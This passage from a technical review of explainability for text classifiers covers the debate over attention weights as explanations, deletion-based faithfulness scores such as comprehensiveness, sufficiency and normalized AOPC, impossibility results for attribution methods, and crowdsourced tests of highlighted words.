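| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.775 | 0.015 | 0.409 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.942 | 0.017 | 0.481 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention can be manipulated, but that searching for replacement weights separately for each text greatly exaggerates how much. In one IMDB example, Jain and Wallace's method put all the weight on a single arbitrary word, while the model trained to imitate the original's predictions still spread it over several words.

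In their last test, they gave the weights from each network to a simpler network that processes each word separately and has to use those weights. If the weights are higher for informative words, they should improve the simpler network's predictions.

| Weights given to the simpler network | SST (F1) | IMDB (F1) | Diabetes (F1) | Anemia (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| equal | 0.812 | 0.863 | 0.404 | 0.873 |
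| its own, learned | 0.817 | 0.888 | 0.699 | 0.920 |
| from the original BiLSTM | 0.824 | 0.905 | 0.753 | 0.931 |
| from an imitator | 0.592 | 0.700 | 0.503 | 0.932 |

The original weights were the best guide on three datasets and nearly tied on the fourth. Wiegreffe and Pinter infer that trained attention captures something meaningful about the words, which an adversary can't easily fake. The result is good evidence that the original highlights fall on informative words, but it doesn't show that the BiLSTM's own predictions depended on those words.

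The imitators in this test used a higher λ than those in the previous table. At that setting, the IMDB imitator has a divergence of 0.615, close to the maximum, and an F1 of 0.905, according to the appendix. Its weights are therefore poor guides to the important words, yet it predicts as well as the original network. This is direct evidence that a classifier can be right just as often with poor highlights as with good ones.

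### Whether an explanation has to be the only one

The two papers disagree more about what an explanation must do than about the results. Jain and Wallace argue that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for the prediction, so a heat map that highlights one of them misleads. They want the model to highlight all plausible explanations when there are several. Wiegreffe and Pinter reply that attention offers "an explanation; not the explanation", and that a second explanation doesn't make the first false.

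Each side also concedes part of the other's case. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that the network might never have produced their alternative weights, and that some readers may be satisfied with one sufficient explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that checking whether very different weights give the same prediction is a reasonable test if an explanation must be faithful and not merely plausible. They say their results should make people hesitate to treat attention as the one true explanation.

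Wiegreffe and Pinter seem right that explanations in general shouldn't have to be unique. If a review calls a film both "dreadful" and "boring", and either word would have been enough for a negative prediction, a map that highlights only one of them is incomplete but not false. The "was" example is different because nobody would accept that word as a reason. The network may still be using the same evidence when attention moves from "waste" to "was", since the BiLSTM state at "was" can contain information from "waste".

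Because the same prediction can come with different attention weights, the weights alone cannot show whether it is correct. Suppose a reader trusts the verdict "negative" when "waste" is highlighted but doubts it when "was" is. The verdict and the gold label are the same in both cases, so either her trust or her doubt is misplaced. Readers can encounter such unusual weights even if nobody substitutes them afterwards, because the trained imitators produce them on every text.

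### Attribution methods instead, or better attention

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, ask why anyone would use attention to show a developer which words mattered most for a prediction. Gradient methods and related techniques usually follow the whole computation from the word embeddings to the output, while attention describes one point in the middle, after the words' representations have already mixed. They also find it odd that researchers judge attention by its agreement with gradients when they could use the gradients directly, which takes one backward pass through the network.

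They don't claim attribution methods are the final answer, since a list of word scores gives little information about how a network combined the words. They also cite a finding by Vashishth and colleagues that random attention weights barely affect text classification, whereas equal weights badly damage translation. Single-text classifiers may therefore be an unusually harsh test of attention. In line with this, *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that Wiegreffe and Pinter's training method failed to produce different attention weights on question answering and on premise-hypothesis pairs.

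Attention has sometimes ranked words better than the alternatives. In *Enjoy the Salience*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021) deleted words from the most to the least salient until BERT's prediction changed, so a lower share of deleted words means a better ranking. On AG News, the share was 43% when ranking by attention, 64% with gradient times input, 63% with integrated gradients and 67% in random order. On SST, the figures were 55%, 65%, 63% and 66%, in the same order. They did not test the L2 norm of the gradient, which did best on BERT in the planted-cue experiments.

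Other researchers have tried to make attention more faithful. Bastings and Filippova recount that Mohankumar and colleagues trained LSTMs to keep the hidden states of different words distinct, and that Tutek and Šnajder tied each state more closely to its own word. Chrysostomou and Aletras steered BERT's attention towards keywords that an algorithm had picked without looking at the labels. The share of words they had to delete to change the prediction fell from 55% to 42% on SST and from 40% to 19% on a reading-comprehension dataset, but rose from 43% to 53% on AG News. F1 stayed at 0.91, 0.76 and 0.93 respectively, so by this measure the highlights became more faithful on two of the three datasets without the predictions becoming more accurate. Researchers have also shown that developers can deliberately make attention maps misleading.

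### Transformers in 2025 and 2026

BERT and today's language models are transformers, which have many attention maps for each text instead of one. The standard BERT has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, or 144 maps, so anyone using attention to explain a prediction has to choose among them or combine them.

A single head can also produce the same output from different sets of weights. *On Identifiability in Transformers* proved this in 2019 for texts with more tokens than there are numbers in each of the head's vectors (64 in BERT). With vectors of one number, three tokens are enough. If their values are 1, 2 and 3, the weights 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 give an average of 2, and so do 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The rest of the network receives the same input either way, so the prediction doesn't change.

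*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) objects, much as Wiegreffe and Pinter did, that this proof ignores how the head calculates its weights. Accounting for that calculation rules out some of the alternative weights, depending on the size of the vectors the head uses to compute them.

Developers can combine the maps by averaging them or by using attention rollout, which multiplies the maps of successive layers to follow information through the network. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found almost no correlation between rollout and average attention in language models, with an *r*² of at most 0.054. A developer could therefore get two nearly unrelated heat maps from the same run without changing any weights.

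Token states also mix more in deep networks. In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) report that by the middle layers a token's state had lost much of its similarity to the original embedding. When they shuffled the embeddings or added noise, the attention maps still looked linguistically sensible, so a sensible-looking map is weak evidence that the model is processing the text sensibly. They give no figures for these attention tests.

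Much recent work uses attention as raw material for an attribution score. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, delete random parts of the input from a set of training examples, measure how the probability of the model's response changes, and learn how much to rely on each head. The score of an input part *s* is then

$$w(s)=\sum_{\ell,h}\theta_{\ell h}\,\text{Attn}_{\ell h}(s)$$

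where θ is the learned reliance on head *h* of layer *ℓ*. They report that this performs about as well as repeating the deletions for every new text, at a fraction of the cost, even for models where averaged attention is quite inaccurate. The deletions supply the evidence of influence that the weights lack on their own.

According to *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), developers still widely use raw attention for debugging, even though it is unreliable as a causal explanation. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), on predicting which laws apply to a legal case, adopts Wiegreffe and Pinter's defence of attention and checks its highlights by removing the sentences with the most attention.

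Methods that don't rely on attention can also produce more than one explanation. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) examines how SHAP, a common way of estimating Shapley values, can explain the same case differently across repeated runs of training and explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) finds that many incompatible explanations of a network's internal mechanism can pass strict causal tests. It raises the possibility that an explanation need not be unique if it serves a stated purpose, such as predicting what the model will do. A heat map could serve the purpose of catching errors if wrong predictions tended to have recognisably different maps from correct ones.

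## Grading explanations by deleting the highlighted words

The dispute over attention never established which heat map described a network correctly. Researchers usually test a heat map by deleting the highlighted words and running the classifier again. If those words mattered, the probability of the predicted class should fall.

Deletion tests compare an explanation with the model's output, not with the gold label, so an explanation of a wrong prediction can still get excellent scores. The scores also depend on how a classifier reacts to text with missing words, and two equally accurate classifiers can react very differently.

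### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled seven datasets with human rationales and proposed two scores that have since become standard. Let *f* be the probability of the class that the model predicts for the full text *x*, and *R* the highlighted words. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=f(x)-f(x\setminus R),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=f(x)-f(R)$$

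where *x* \ *R* is the text without the highlighted words. High comprehensiveness suggests that the model relied on those words. Low sufficiency suggests that they were enough for the prediction.

Suppose a classifier gives a review a 0.90 probability of being positive. Without the highlighted words the probability is 0.40, and with only those words it is 0.85. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05, both good scores. Neither formula uses the gold label, so the scores would be the same even if the praise was sarcastic, the annotators had labeled the review negative, and the prediction was therefore wrong.

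The linear attack classifier illustrates the same point, and we know its contributions exactly. It wrongly labels "Troops close bombed bridges" as "no attack", with a probability of 0.57. The table shows test results for three possible sets of highlights for that prediction. We calculated the differences before rounding.

| Highlighted words | Probability without them | Probability with only them | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
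|---|---|---|---|---|
| "close", "bridges" | 0.35 | 0.92 | 0.22 | −0.34 |
| "bombed" | 0.89 | 0.43 | −0.32 | 0.15 |
| none | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.00 | −0.24 |

"Close" and "bridges" score well because they push the classifier towards its wrong prediction, while "bombed" scores badly because it counts against that prediction. Highlighting nothing gets a better sufficiency score than highlighting "bombed", since the classifier predicts "no attack" for an empty text from its constant term alone. We therefore learn little from sufficiency when the predicted class is also the model's default.

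A list of word scores has no natural cut-off between highlighted words and the rest. DeYoung and colleagues therefore test the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and average the results. This average is called the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. They also score random orderings for comparison. The table shows comprehensiveness and then sufficiency for four of their datasets, using BERT with an LSTM on top. FEVER asks whether a source text supports a claim, CoS-E has multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, and e-SNLI adds rationales to SNLI.

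| Dataset | Model's F1 (CoS-E: accuracy) | Attention | Gradient | LIME | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 0.970 | 0.129, 0.097 | 0.142, 0.112 | 0.187, 0.093 | 0.058, 0.330 |
| FEVER | 0.870 | 0.037, 0.122 | 0.059, 0.136 | 0.212, 0.014 | 0.034, 0.122 |
| CoS-E | 0.487 | 0.080, 0.217 | 0.124, 0.226 | 0.223, 0.143 | 0.072, 0.224 |
| e-SNLI | 0.960 | 0.105, 0.583 | 0.180, 0.472 | 0.437, 0.389 | 0.081, 0.487 |

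A model evidently does not have to be accurate for its explanations to score well. The CoS-E model gets more than half of its questions wrong, yet LIME's comprehensiveness is higher on that dataset than on the movie reviews, where the model is almost always right. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because the questions average 28 tokens and the reviews 774.

LIME had the highest comprehensiveness on six of the seven datasets, although people reversed its ranking in an experiment described in the next section. Attention barely beat a random order on FEVER and had worse sufficiency than a random order on e-SNLI. But it agreed best with the human rationales on five datasets, including CoS-E, where LIME agreed with them less than random scores did (0.544 against 0.594). Ranking the methods by their agreement with human rationales would therefore give quite a different order from ranking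 them by the deletion tests.

### How classifiers react to masked text

When the probability falls after words are deleted, the model may have relied on those words, or it may be reacting to a text unlike any in its training data. The same doubt applies to Ghaeini and colleagues' experiment with deleted triggers.

Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Robust Infidelity*, looked for this effect in BERT and RoBERTa classifiers that other researchers had trained on the same four tasks. They ranked the words of each text by integrated gradients and replaced them with the "unknown word" token, starting with the highest-ranked, until the prediction changed. Their fidelity score is 100 minus the average percentage of words replaced, and a text whose prediction never changes counts as 100%  replaced. In the table, the first figure in each cell is for BERT and the second for RoBERTa.

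| Dataset | F1 | Fidelity | Predictions that never changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film-review sentences) | 91.0, 92.0 | 49.1, 45.5 | 35.0, 35.5 |
| Wikipedia comments (toxicity) | 90.3, 90.7 | 30.4, 11.8 | 9.0, 86.0 |
| Civil Comments (toxicity) | 83.6, 83.0 | 10.3, 5.0 | 88.0, 94.0 |
| Climate-change tweets | 65.0, 74.6 | 67.8, 72.2 | 5.5, 14.0 |

On the Wikipedia comments, the two classifiers are about equally accurate, but BERT's fidelity is more than twice RoBERTa's. About 91% of these comments are harmless, and deleting words from a harmless comment doesn't make it toxic. RoBERTa was therefore mostly right to keep its answer, and Crothers and colleagues suggest that its low score reflects useful robustness. BERT changed its answer on 91% of the comments. If the sample had the same mix of labels as the dataset, BERT must have called most of the harmless comments toxic at some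 point, and this odd behaviour raised its score.

The figures also imply that the order of the two classifiers reverses among the comments whose prediction changed. In those comments, deleting about 16% of the words was enough to change RoBERTa's prediction, compared with about 67% for BERT. This does not show that RoBERTa's highlights are better, because the two groups contain different comments. The reversal does mean that fidelity on this dataset mostly measures how often a prediction changes at all.

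The classifier rates the film-review phrase "The beautiful images and solemn words" positive with a probability of 0.991. Integrated gradients ranks "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" highest. Replacing all three with the unknown-word token lowers the probability to 0.717, but deleting them lowers it only to 0.880. Their comprehensiveness, which measures this drop, is therefore 0.27 with replacement and 0.11 with deletion. When Crothers and colleagues continued replacing words, the probability rose again, reaching 0.948 when only "words" was left.

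They also compared the networks' internal representations of masked and ordinary texts. The more words they masked, the further the representations moved from those of the original dataset. On SST-2, where a sentence averages about 12 tokens, masking two moved the representations far from those of ordinary sentences. They infer that this distance probably causes the erratic predictions. That is plausible, but their measurements show only that the two occur together.

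A high fidelity score can indicate a weakness in the classifier. A BERT classifier labels a news item about Venezuela's "recall vote" as world news. Masking "vote" changes the label to business, which raises fidelity. Replacing "vote" with "election" also changes the label to business, although the story is the same. Fidelity is higher here because the classifier depends so heavily on one word that a near-synonym can break the prediction.

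Crothers and colleagues accept masking as a way to compare explanations of the same model, but not as a way to compare different models. They therefore also reject Yoo and Qi's earlier suggestion that RoBERTa is less interpretable than BERT. They cite Zafar and colleagues' finding that even explanations of untrained classifiers score well above random masking, which is evidence against the idea that a good score reflects reasons the model has learned.

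### A different scale for every model

In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2025) trace part of the problem to the range of scores that a model allows. They start with two linear models small enough to check by hand, each with four inputs, all equal to 1. They average the drop in output over all deletion steps.

| Weights of the four inputs | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
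| 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.0, 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.35 |

The weights are the explanation here, so both explanations are perfectly faithful. In the first model, deleting the inputs from most to least important lowers the output by a total of 0.4, then 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, which averages 0.75. The second model scores better only because it relies mainly on one input.

Comprehensiveness also depends on how a model combines words. If the model needs two words together, deleting either one lowers its output, but if either word is enough, the output falls only after both are deleted. Edin and colleagues built two models that differ only in this respect. The best possible comprehensiveness was 0.925 for the model that needs the words together and 0.6 for the model that needs only one.

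To see how much real classifiers differ, they tried every possible order of deletion on short Yelp reviews. The highest achievable score was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa classifier trained on IMDB and around 0.8 for a BERT classifier trained on Yelp. A comprehensiveness of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first classifier and poor for the second. Their correction, Normalized AOPC, rescales each score to the range available for that model and text:

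$$\text{NAOPC}=\frac{\text{AOPC}-\text{lowest possible}}{\text{highest possible}-\text{lowest possible}}$$

Both linear models now get a comprehensiveness of 1 and a sufficiency of 0, the best possible values.

Edin and colleagues ranked classifiers and attribution methods before and after the correction to find out which rankings it changes. The table gives the agreement between the rankings before and after as Kendall's τ, where 1 means they are identical.

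| Texts | Models, by comprehensiveness | Models, by sufficiency | Methods, by comprehensiveness | Methods, by sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

The correction can change the ranking of models a great deal, but the ranking of attribution methods within one model mostly stays the same. On the short Yelp reviews, for example, DecompX scored 0.61 for comprehensiveness on one model and 0.51 on another. The correction reversed that order by changing the scores to 0.69 and 0.84.

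Edin and colleagues list eleven published studies whose comparisons between models are now in doubt, though they did not rerun them. One is Chrysostomou and Aletras's study of steered attention. Its results in the previous section count how many words must be deleted before the prediction changes. Edin and colleagues suspect that such counts have the same flaw, because a model that relies on fewer words will change its prediction sooner, however faithful its highlights are. The steered classifiers may therefore have come to depend on fewer words without their highlights becoming more faithful. DeYoung and colleagues' ranking of LIME above attention is less open to this doubt, because both methods explained the same models.

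The correction takes a lot of computing. Trying every order is feasible only for very short texts, so Edin and colleagues use beam search, which requires about *BN*² runs of the model for *N* words and a beam of *B* orders. With a beam of 5, a 100-word text took around one minute on an A100 graphics processor, and a 512-token text took about ten. AG News needed a beam of 1,000, so at the same number of runs per minute, a typical 37-word item would take nearly half an hour.

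Normalisation also doesn't solve the problem of unfamiliar inputs. The highest and lowest possible scores come from masked texts too, so if a model's predictions on those texts are strange, both the limits and the scores will be distorted.

### Better scores without better highlights

Because the scores depend so much on the model, a developer can raise them without improving the attribution method. Crothers and colleagues trained their classifiers further on texts altered by adversarial attacks, which are small edits designed to cause errors, and measured fidelity again on ordinary texts with the same attribution method, integrated gradients. RoBERTa's fidelity on Civil Comments rose from 5.0 to between 60.3 and 86.9, depending on the attack. BERT's on SST-2 changed little, from 49.1 to between 45.4 and 49.9. The RoBERTa classifiers may have come to rely on fewer words, or they may only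 have reacted differently to the unknown-word token, and fidelity scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

A developer could also manipulate the scores on purpose. The developer could train a classifier to answer complete texts as before, so that users notice no difference, but to give the answer it gave for the full text a probability of 0.10 when a few words are missing and 0.90 when most are missing. A prediction with a probability of 0.90 on the full text would then have a comprehensiveness of 0.80 and a sufficiency of 0 for almost any short list of highlights. Scoring random highlights, as DeYoung and colleagues do, would expose the manipulation, because they would score as well as the highlights being tested.

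### Retraining on text with the words removed

Retraining the model can address the problem of unfamiliar text. Hooker and colleagues' ROAR ("remove and retrain") deletes the inputs that a method ranks highest, trains a new model on what remains, and measures its accuracy. If the ranking is good, accuracy should fall more than it does after random deletion. DeYoung and colleagues note that their own averaged scores are similar in concept, except that computing them reuses the existing model instead of retraining for each share of deleted words.

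A retrained model can learn from words that the original ignored. If a review calls a film both "dreadful" and "boring" and the original classifier used only "dreadful", a classifier trained without "dreadful" can use "boring" instead and remain accurate. The attribution method then looks useless even though it found the right word. In a version of the test for text, Madsen and colleagues (2022) mask the supposedly important words recursively, retraining after each round, so that "boring" can be masked in a later round.

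Testing four attribution methods by retraining, at five levels of deletion and with five random starts for each combination, takes 100 training runs per dataset. Comprehensiveness needs only a few extra runs of a trained model on each text. Retraining also evaluates an attribution method across a whole dataset, so it can't show whether a particular explanation is faithful. Unlike comprehensiveness, it measures accuracy against the gold label, so it tests whether the highlighted words help to predict that label, which is not quite the same as whether the original model used them.

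An alternative that takes less computation is to add randomly masked texts to the training data once and test explanations on the resulting classifier. Only someone who controls the training can do this, and the scores apply to the new classifier, not the one already in use. Training on incomplete text also doesn't guarantee sensible predictions. Feng and colleagues' input reduction still found very short fragments after the model was fine-tuned on randomly shortened texts.

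Edin and colleagues use a much less demanding method. Following a recommendation by Hase and colleagues (2021), they replace words with the mask token, which at least appeared in BERT's original training. GPT-2 has no mask token, so they used its end-of-sequence token. Planted cues avoid the problem altogether, but they can't be used to grade the explanation of an ordinary text.

### Three measures, three winners

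Even with a perfect way to delete words, researchers would have to decide what a good explanation should predict. Infidelity, a measure by Yeh and colleagues, asks whether the sizes of the scores are right. For word scores φ and random changes *I* to the input,

$$\text{infidelity}=\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(\phi\cdot I-[f(x)-f(x-I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

If each change deletes one word, this measure is the average squared difference between a word's score and the drop in the model's output when that word is deleted, so lower values are better.

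Shanklin and colleagues use a single model with four inputs, treated here as words, to prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can contradict one another. Dividing their figures by 20 turns the model's outputs into probabilities. The model gives its prediction a probability of 1.00 on the full text. Deleting only the first word lowers this by 0.60, only the second by 0.15, only the third by 0.10 and only the fourth by 0.05. The table compares three explanations of that prediction, using each explanation's two highest-scoring words to measure sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

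| Explanation | Scores of the four words | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.000 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.10, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.064 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.10, 0.05, 0.20, 0.15 | 0.070 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

A different explanation scores best on each measure. Explanation A gives the exact effect of deleting each word by itself, but it scores worst on the other two measures because its top two words alone yield a probability of only 0.05. Explanation C scores best on comprehensiveness, even though its score for the first word is only a sixth of that word's actual effect.

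The model is artificial, but DeYoung and colleagues' averages contain real reversals. On five of their seven datasets, gradients scored better than attention on comprehensiveness but worse on sufficiency. The gaps in sufficiency were small, between 0.009 and 0.015, so these reversals are weaker evidence than the artificial ones.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that an explanation is faithful if it makes an accurate claim about the model, but that highlighted words alone don't specify the claim. The claim may be that the prediction depends on these words, which comprehensiveness tests, or that these words are enough for the prediction, which sufficiency tests. With a list of scores, the claim may also be about how far the output will move, which infidelity tests. They therefore don't conclude that two of the three measures must be wrong. The right measure depends on how people will use the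 explanation.

Their main example is the notice a US lender must send when it refuses credit, stating the principal reasons. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to the log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values give 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice with room for two reasons would name missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either of the first two factors would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. The notice would therefore give the applicant no reason to check the record of credit use for errors.

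The notice could fairly describe how the factors shared responsibility and still be a poor guide to what the applicant should correct. Shanklin and colleagues do not offer a single replacement rule, because deleting factors one at a time also fails in some cases. If either of two faults is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one changes nothing, so deleting one at a time would make both appear irrelevant.

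This argument seems right for choosing between measures, but it also makes it hard to interpret a report that calls an explanation "faithful" without saying more. A developer who reports a good comprehensiveness score has tested one claim about the model, but readers may take the highlights as evidence for a different one.

### What SHAP and integrated gradients cannot guarantee

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general limit, which applies to every attribution method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Completeness, as before, means that the scores add up to the difference between the output and the baseline's output. Linearity here means that if a model adds up separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

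The theorem concerns questions about how the output would respond if one input changed somewhat, such as whether raising the input would raise the output, or whether the output depends on that input at all. In the worst case, no rule that answers such questions from the scores alone can do better than guessing. The share of real effects that the rule is guaranteed to detect can't exceed the rate of false alarms it may produce.

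A model with one input shows why. Suppose the model outputs 0 at the baseline input of 0, and 1 at the actual input of 1. Completeness fixes the input's score at 1. If the output rises steadily between the two points, a slightly larger input would raise it further. If the output instead climbs to 2 halfway and is falling by the time the input reaches 1, a slightly larger input would lower it. The score is 1 in both cases because it depends on the distant baseline as well as on the model's behaviour near the actual input.

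The proof makes two assumptions. First, the input can vary around its current value, and the baseline lies at least partly outside the range that the question covers. Second, the family of possible models is flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the input with a simple piecewise linear function elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size usually meet the second assumption.

This is a worst-case result, and training might favour models for which SHAP scores are informative. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, training ten networks on each. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, where the networks may have been simpler, but no method did much better than guessing on the images.

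None of the experiments used text, and the theorem assumes inputs that vary continuously. Bilodeau and colleagues say the same proof would work for inputs with more than a few distinct values, which would cover replacing a word with any other in the vocabulary. A word that is either present or absent has only two values, so the theorem does not directly rule out using Shapley values to predict the effect of deleting it. Such predictions can still fail. In "not good", for example, "good" has a positive Shapley value, but deleting it would make the output less negative.

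The theorem does not rule out every approach. For linear models, most attribution methods recover the model's behaviour correctly. Gradients reliably show whether the output responds to a sufficiently small change. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and running the model on many altered inputs. They calculate how many runs it takes to check whether a 5% change to an input can move the output by more than 1%, for a model whose output never changes faster than its input. Checking ten inputs together takes roughly 20,000 runs for a detection rate above 90% with no false alarms. By their formula, checking a single input takes only five runs.

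For text, the corresponding check is to replace a word with plausible alternatives, such as "Panthers" for "Broncos" in the football question, and see whether the prediction changes.

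## People shown only the highlighted words of misclassified texts

The sufficiency test gives a classifier only the highlighted words of a text. In *Evaluating Saliency Explanations in NLP by Crowdsourcing*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) gave the highlighted words to people instead and asked them to guess the label.

People who saw only the five words that the best attribution method ranked highest could usually name the gold label when BERT had classified the text correctly, but usually not when it had misclassified the text. Lu and colleagues take this to mean that the highlights explain BERT's errors. Their results only partly support this, because people still did badly on the misclassified news items when they could read almost every word.

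### Guessing the label from a few words

Lu and colleagues trained BERT on IMDB film reviews and on AG News, a dataset of news items labelled world, sports, business or science. From each dataset they took 100 texts that BERT classified correctly and 100 that it misclassified. Seven attribution methods and a random baseline ranked the words of each text. Crowd workers saw the top 5, 10, 20, 30 or 40 words, with a dot in place of every hidden word, and chose a class or "I don't know".

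Half of the 800 workers judged words from the misclassified texts, and five workers judged each set of words. A text counted as recognised only if the gold label got more votes than any other answer, so a tie or a majority for "I don't know" counted as a failure. The table gives the percentage of texts that workers recognised from five words. DeepLIFT, one of the seven methods, takes the difference between the network's output and its output for a reference input, and traces that difference back through the layers to the words.

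| Ranking | IMDB, BERT right | AG News, BERT right | IMDB, BERT wrong | AG News, BERT wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| integrated gradients | 74 | 79 | 21 | 50 |
| gradient | 75 | 65 | 33 | 29 |
| attention, all layers | 66 | 73 | 15 | 24 |
| attention, last layer | 53 | 56 | 12 | 22 |
| DeepLIFT | 52 | 61 | 29 | 28 |
| gradient times input | 46 | 61 | 28 | 26 |
| LIME | 30 | 33 | 14 | 18 |
| random | 25 | 46 | 19 | 15 |

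Integrated gradients had the best overall score on the correctly classified texts of both datasets. Random words did much better on AG News than on IMDB, probably because five words are about a seventh of a typical news item but a tiny part of most film reviews.

The methods highlighted quite different words. On 100 film reviews, the top 40 words from integrated gradients overlapped by 40% with those from plain gradients and by 35% with those from attention averaged over all layers. LIME's overlap with every other method was between 28% and 30%. Two random sets of 40 words from a 140-word review would overlap by 29% on average, so LIME's overlap with the others may be hardly more than chance. Gradient times input and DeepLIFT shared 87% of their words, but no other pair shared more than 58%.

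When people saw only the highlighted words, LIME had the lowest overall scores, slightly below random words, with 39.0 against 42.9 on IMDB and 62.9 against 64.1 on AG News. Yet LIME usually does best on deletion tests. Lu and colleagues cite Pruthi and colleagues' results for BERT on IMDB, where LIME had a comprehensiveness of 0.32 and a sufficiency of 0.06, compared with 0.17 and 0.13 for integrated gradients and 0.04 and 0.29 for random words.

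One negative review shows how the two rankings can differ. Five of the seven methods put "dull" among their top five words, while LIME chose "sense", "woman", "for", "about" and "couple". Deleting "for" and "about" may change BERT's output, but those words don't help a person guess the verdict. The comparison is inexact because Pruthi and colleagues ran LIME separately, and nobody ran a deletion test on the highlights the workers saw.

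### Why people did worse when BERT was wrong

Lu and colleagues argue that people failed on the misclassified texts because BERT had not given weight to the words that would have led to the correct answer. But a worker can miss the gold label for several reasons. The highlighted words may support BERT's wrong answer, and so explain its error well. They may be uninformative, like "for" and "about". Or the text may be hard to classify whichever words a method picks. Lu and colleagues accept that difficulty played a part, because the random baseline fell too, from 25% to 19% on IMDB and from 46% to 15% on AG News.

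On AG News, the difficulty of the texts probably accounts for most of the fall. A typical item has about 37 words, so workers who saw 40 words read all or nearly all of it, however the words were ranked. They recognised 73% to 81% of the items that BERT had classified correctly, but only 21% to 26% of those it had misclassified. The choice of highlights therefore cannot explain that gap.

Some of the gold labels may also be debatable. The instructions to workers illustrate the science class with a report that an Indian software company is about to list its shares on the stock exchange. Many readers would call that business news. If BERT did too, its prediction would count as an error, even though "stock" and "share" are sensible reasons to choose the business label.

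With words highlighted by integrated gradients, workers did worse on the same misclassified items when they saw more words. They chose the gold label for 50% of the items from five words, 40% from ten and only 26% from forty, which was almost the whole item. If the five words had been BERT's reasons for the wrong class, they should have led people to the wrong class.

Lu and colleagues suggest that completeness allows integrated gradients to highlight important words that the model could still learn to use. Completeness only fixes the sum of the scores, so this explains little. A simpler possibility is that they computed the scores for the gold label's class instead of the class BERT predicted. The highlights would then show evidence for the correct answer that other words had outweighed, like "bombed" in the headline about the bridges. Lu and colleagues do not state which class they computed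 the scores for.

Extra words sometimes misled people about correctly classified texts as well. With words highlighted by integrated gradients, workers recognised one review as negative from 5 or 10 words but not from 20 or more. The same kind of reversal happened with 28 of the 100 IMDB reviews and 15 of the 100 news items. Different workers judged each version, so some of these reversals are probably due to chance.

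The IMDB results fit Lu and colleagues' reading somewhat better, but they are hard to interpret. With only two classes, a worker who didn't choose the gold label for a misclassified review either chose BERT's wrong class or answered "I don't know". Workers shown five random words from a correctly classified review chose the gold label only 25% of the time. Random guessing would give about 50%, so many must have answered "I don't know". The 21% for integrated gradients on misclassified reviews could therefore mean that the highlights misled most workers or left most of them undecided.

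Workers recognised 49% of the misclassified reviews when shown 30 random words, but only 31% to 44% when shown 30 words chosen by one of the seven attribution methods. This would be expected if the methods favoured words that support the wrong class. The evidence is weak, however, because all seven comparisons rely on the same random result, and with 40 words the random baseline fell to 38%, equal to the average of the seven methods. Lu and colleagues have published the workers' individual answers, so someone could count how often workers chose the class that BERT predicted.

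### Crediting people who guess the classifier's mistake

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, graded people's guesses against the classifier's prediction, so an explanation of an error scored well if it led people to make the same error.

One experiment used convolutional networks trained to classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative, and abstracts of scientific papers as computer science, mathematics or physics. For each dataset, it included 100 texts that the network had classified with more than 90% confidence, half of them wrongly. People saw only the three words or phrases with the highest attribution scores and guessed the class. Crowd workers judged the reviews, and students and graduates in technical subjects judged the abstracts.

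An attribution method gained 1 point when a person confidently guessed the class the classifier had predicted, and 0.5 when the person made the same guess without confidence. It lost the same amounts when the person guessed a different class, and scored 0 when the person had no preference. The table gives average scores for some of the nine methods. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni developed the second and third themselves for convolutional networks, and both select phrases.

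| Method | Reviews, network right | Reviews, network wrong | Abstracts, network right | Abstracts, network wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Grad-CAM-Text | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| decision trees | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.32 |
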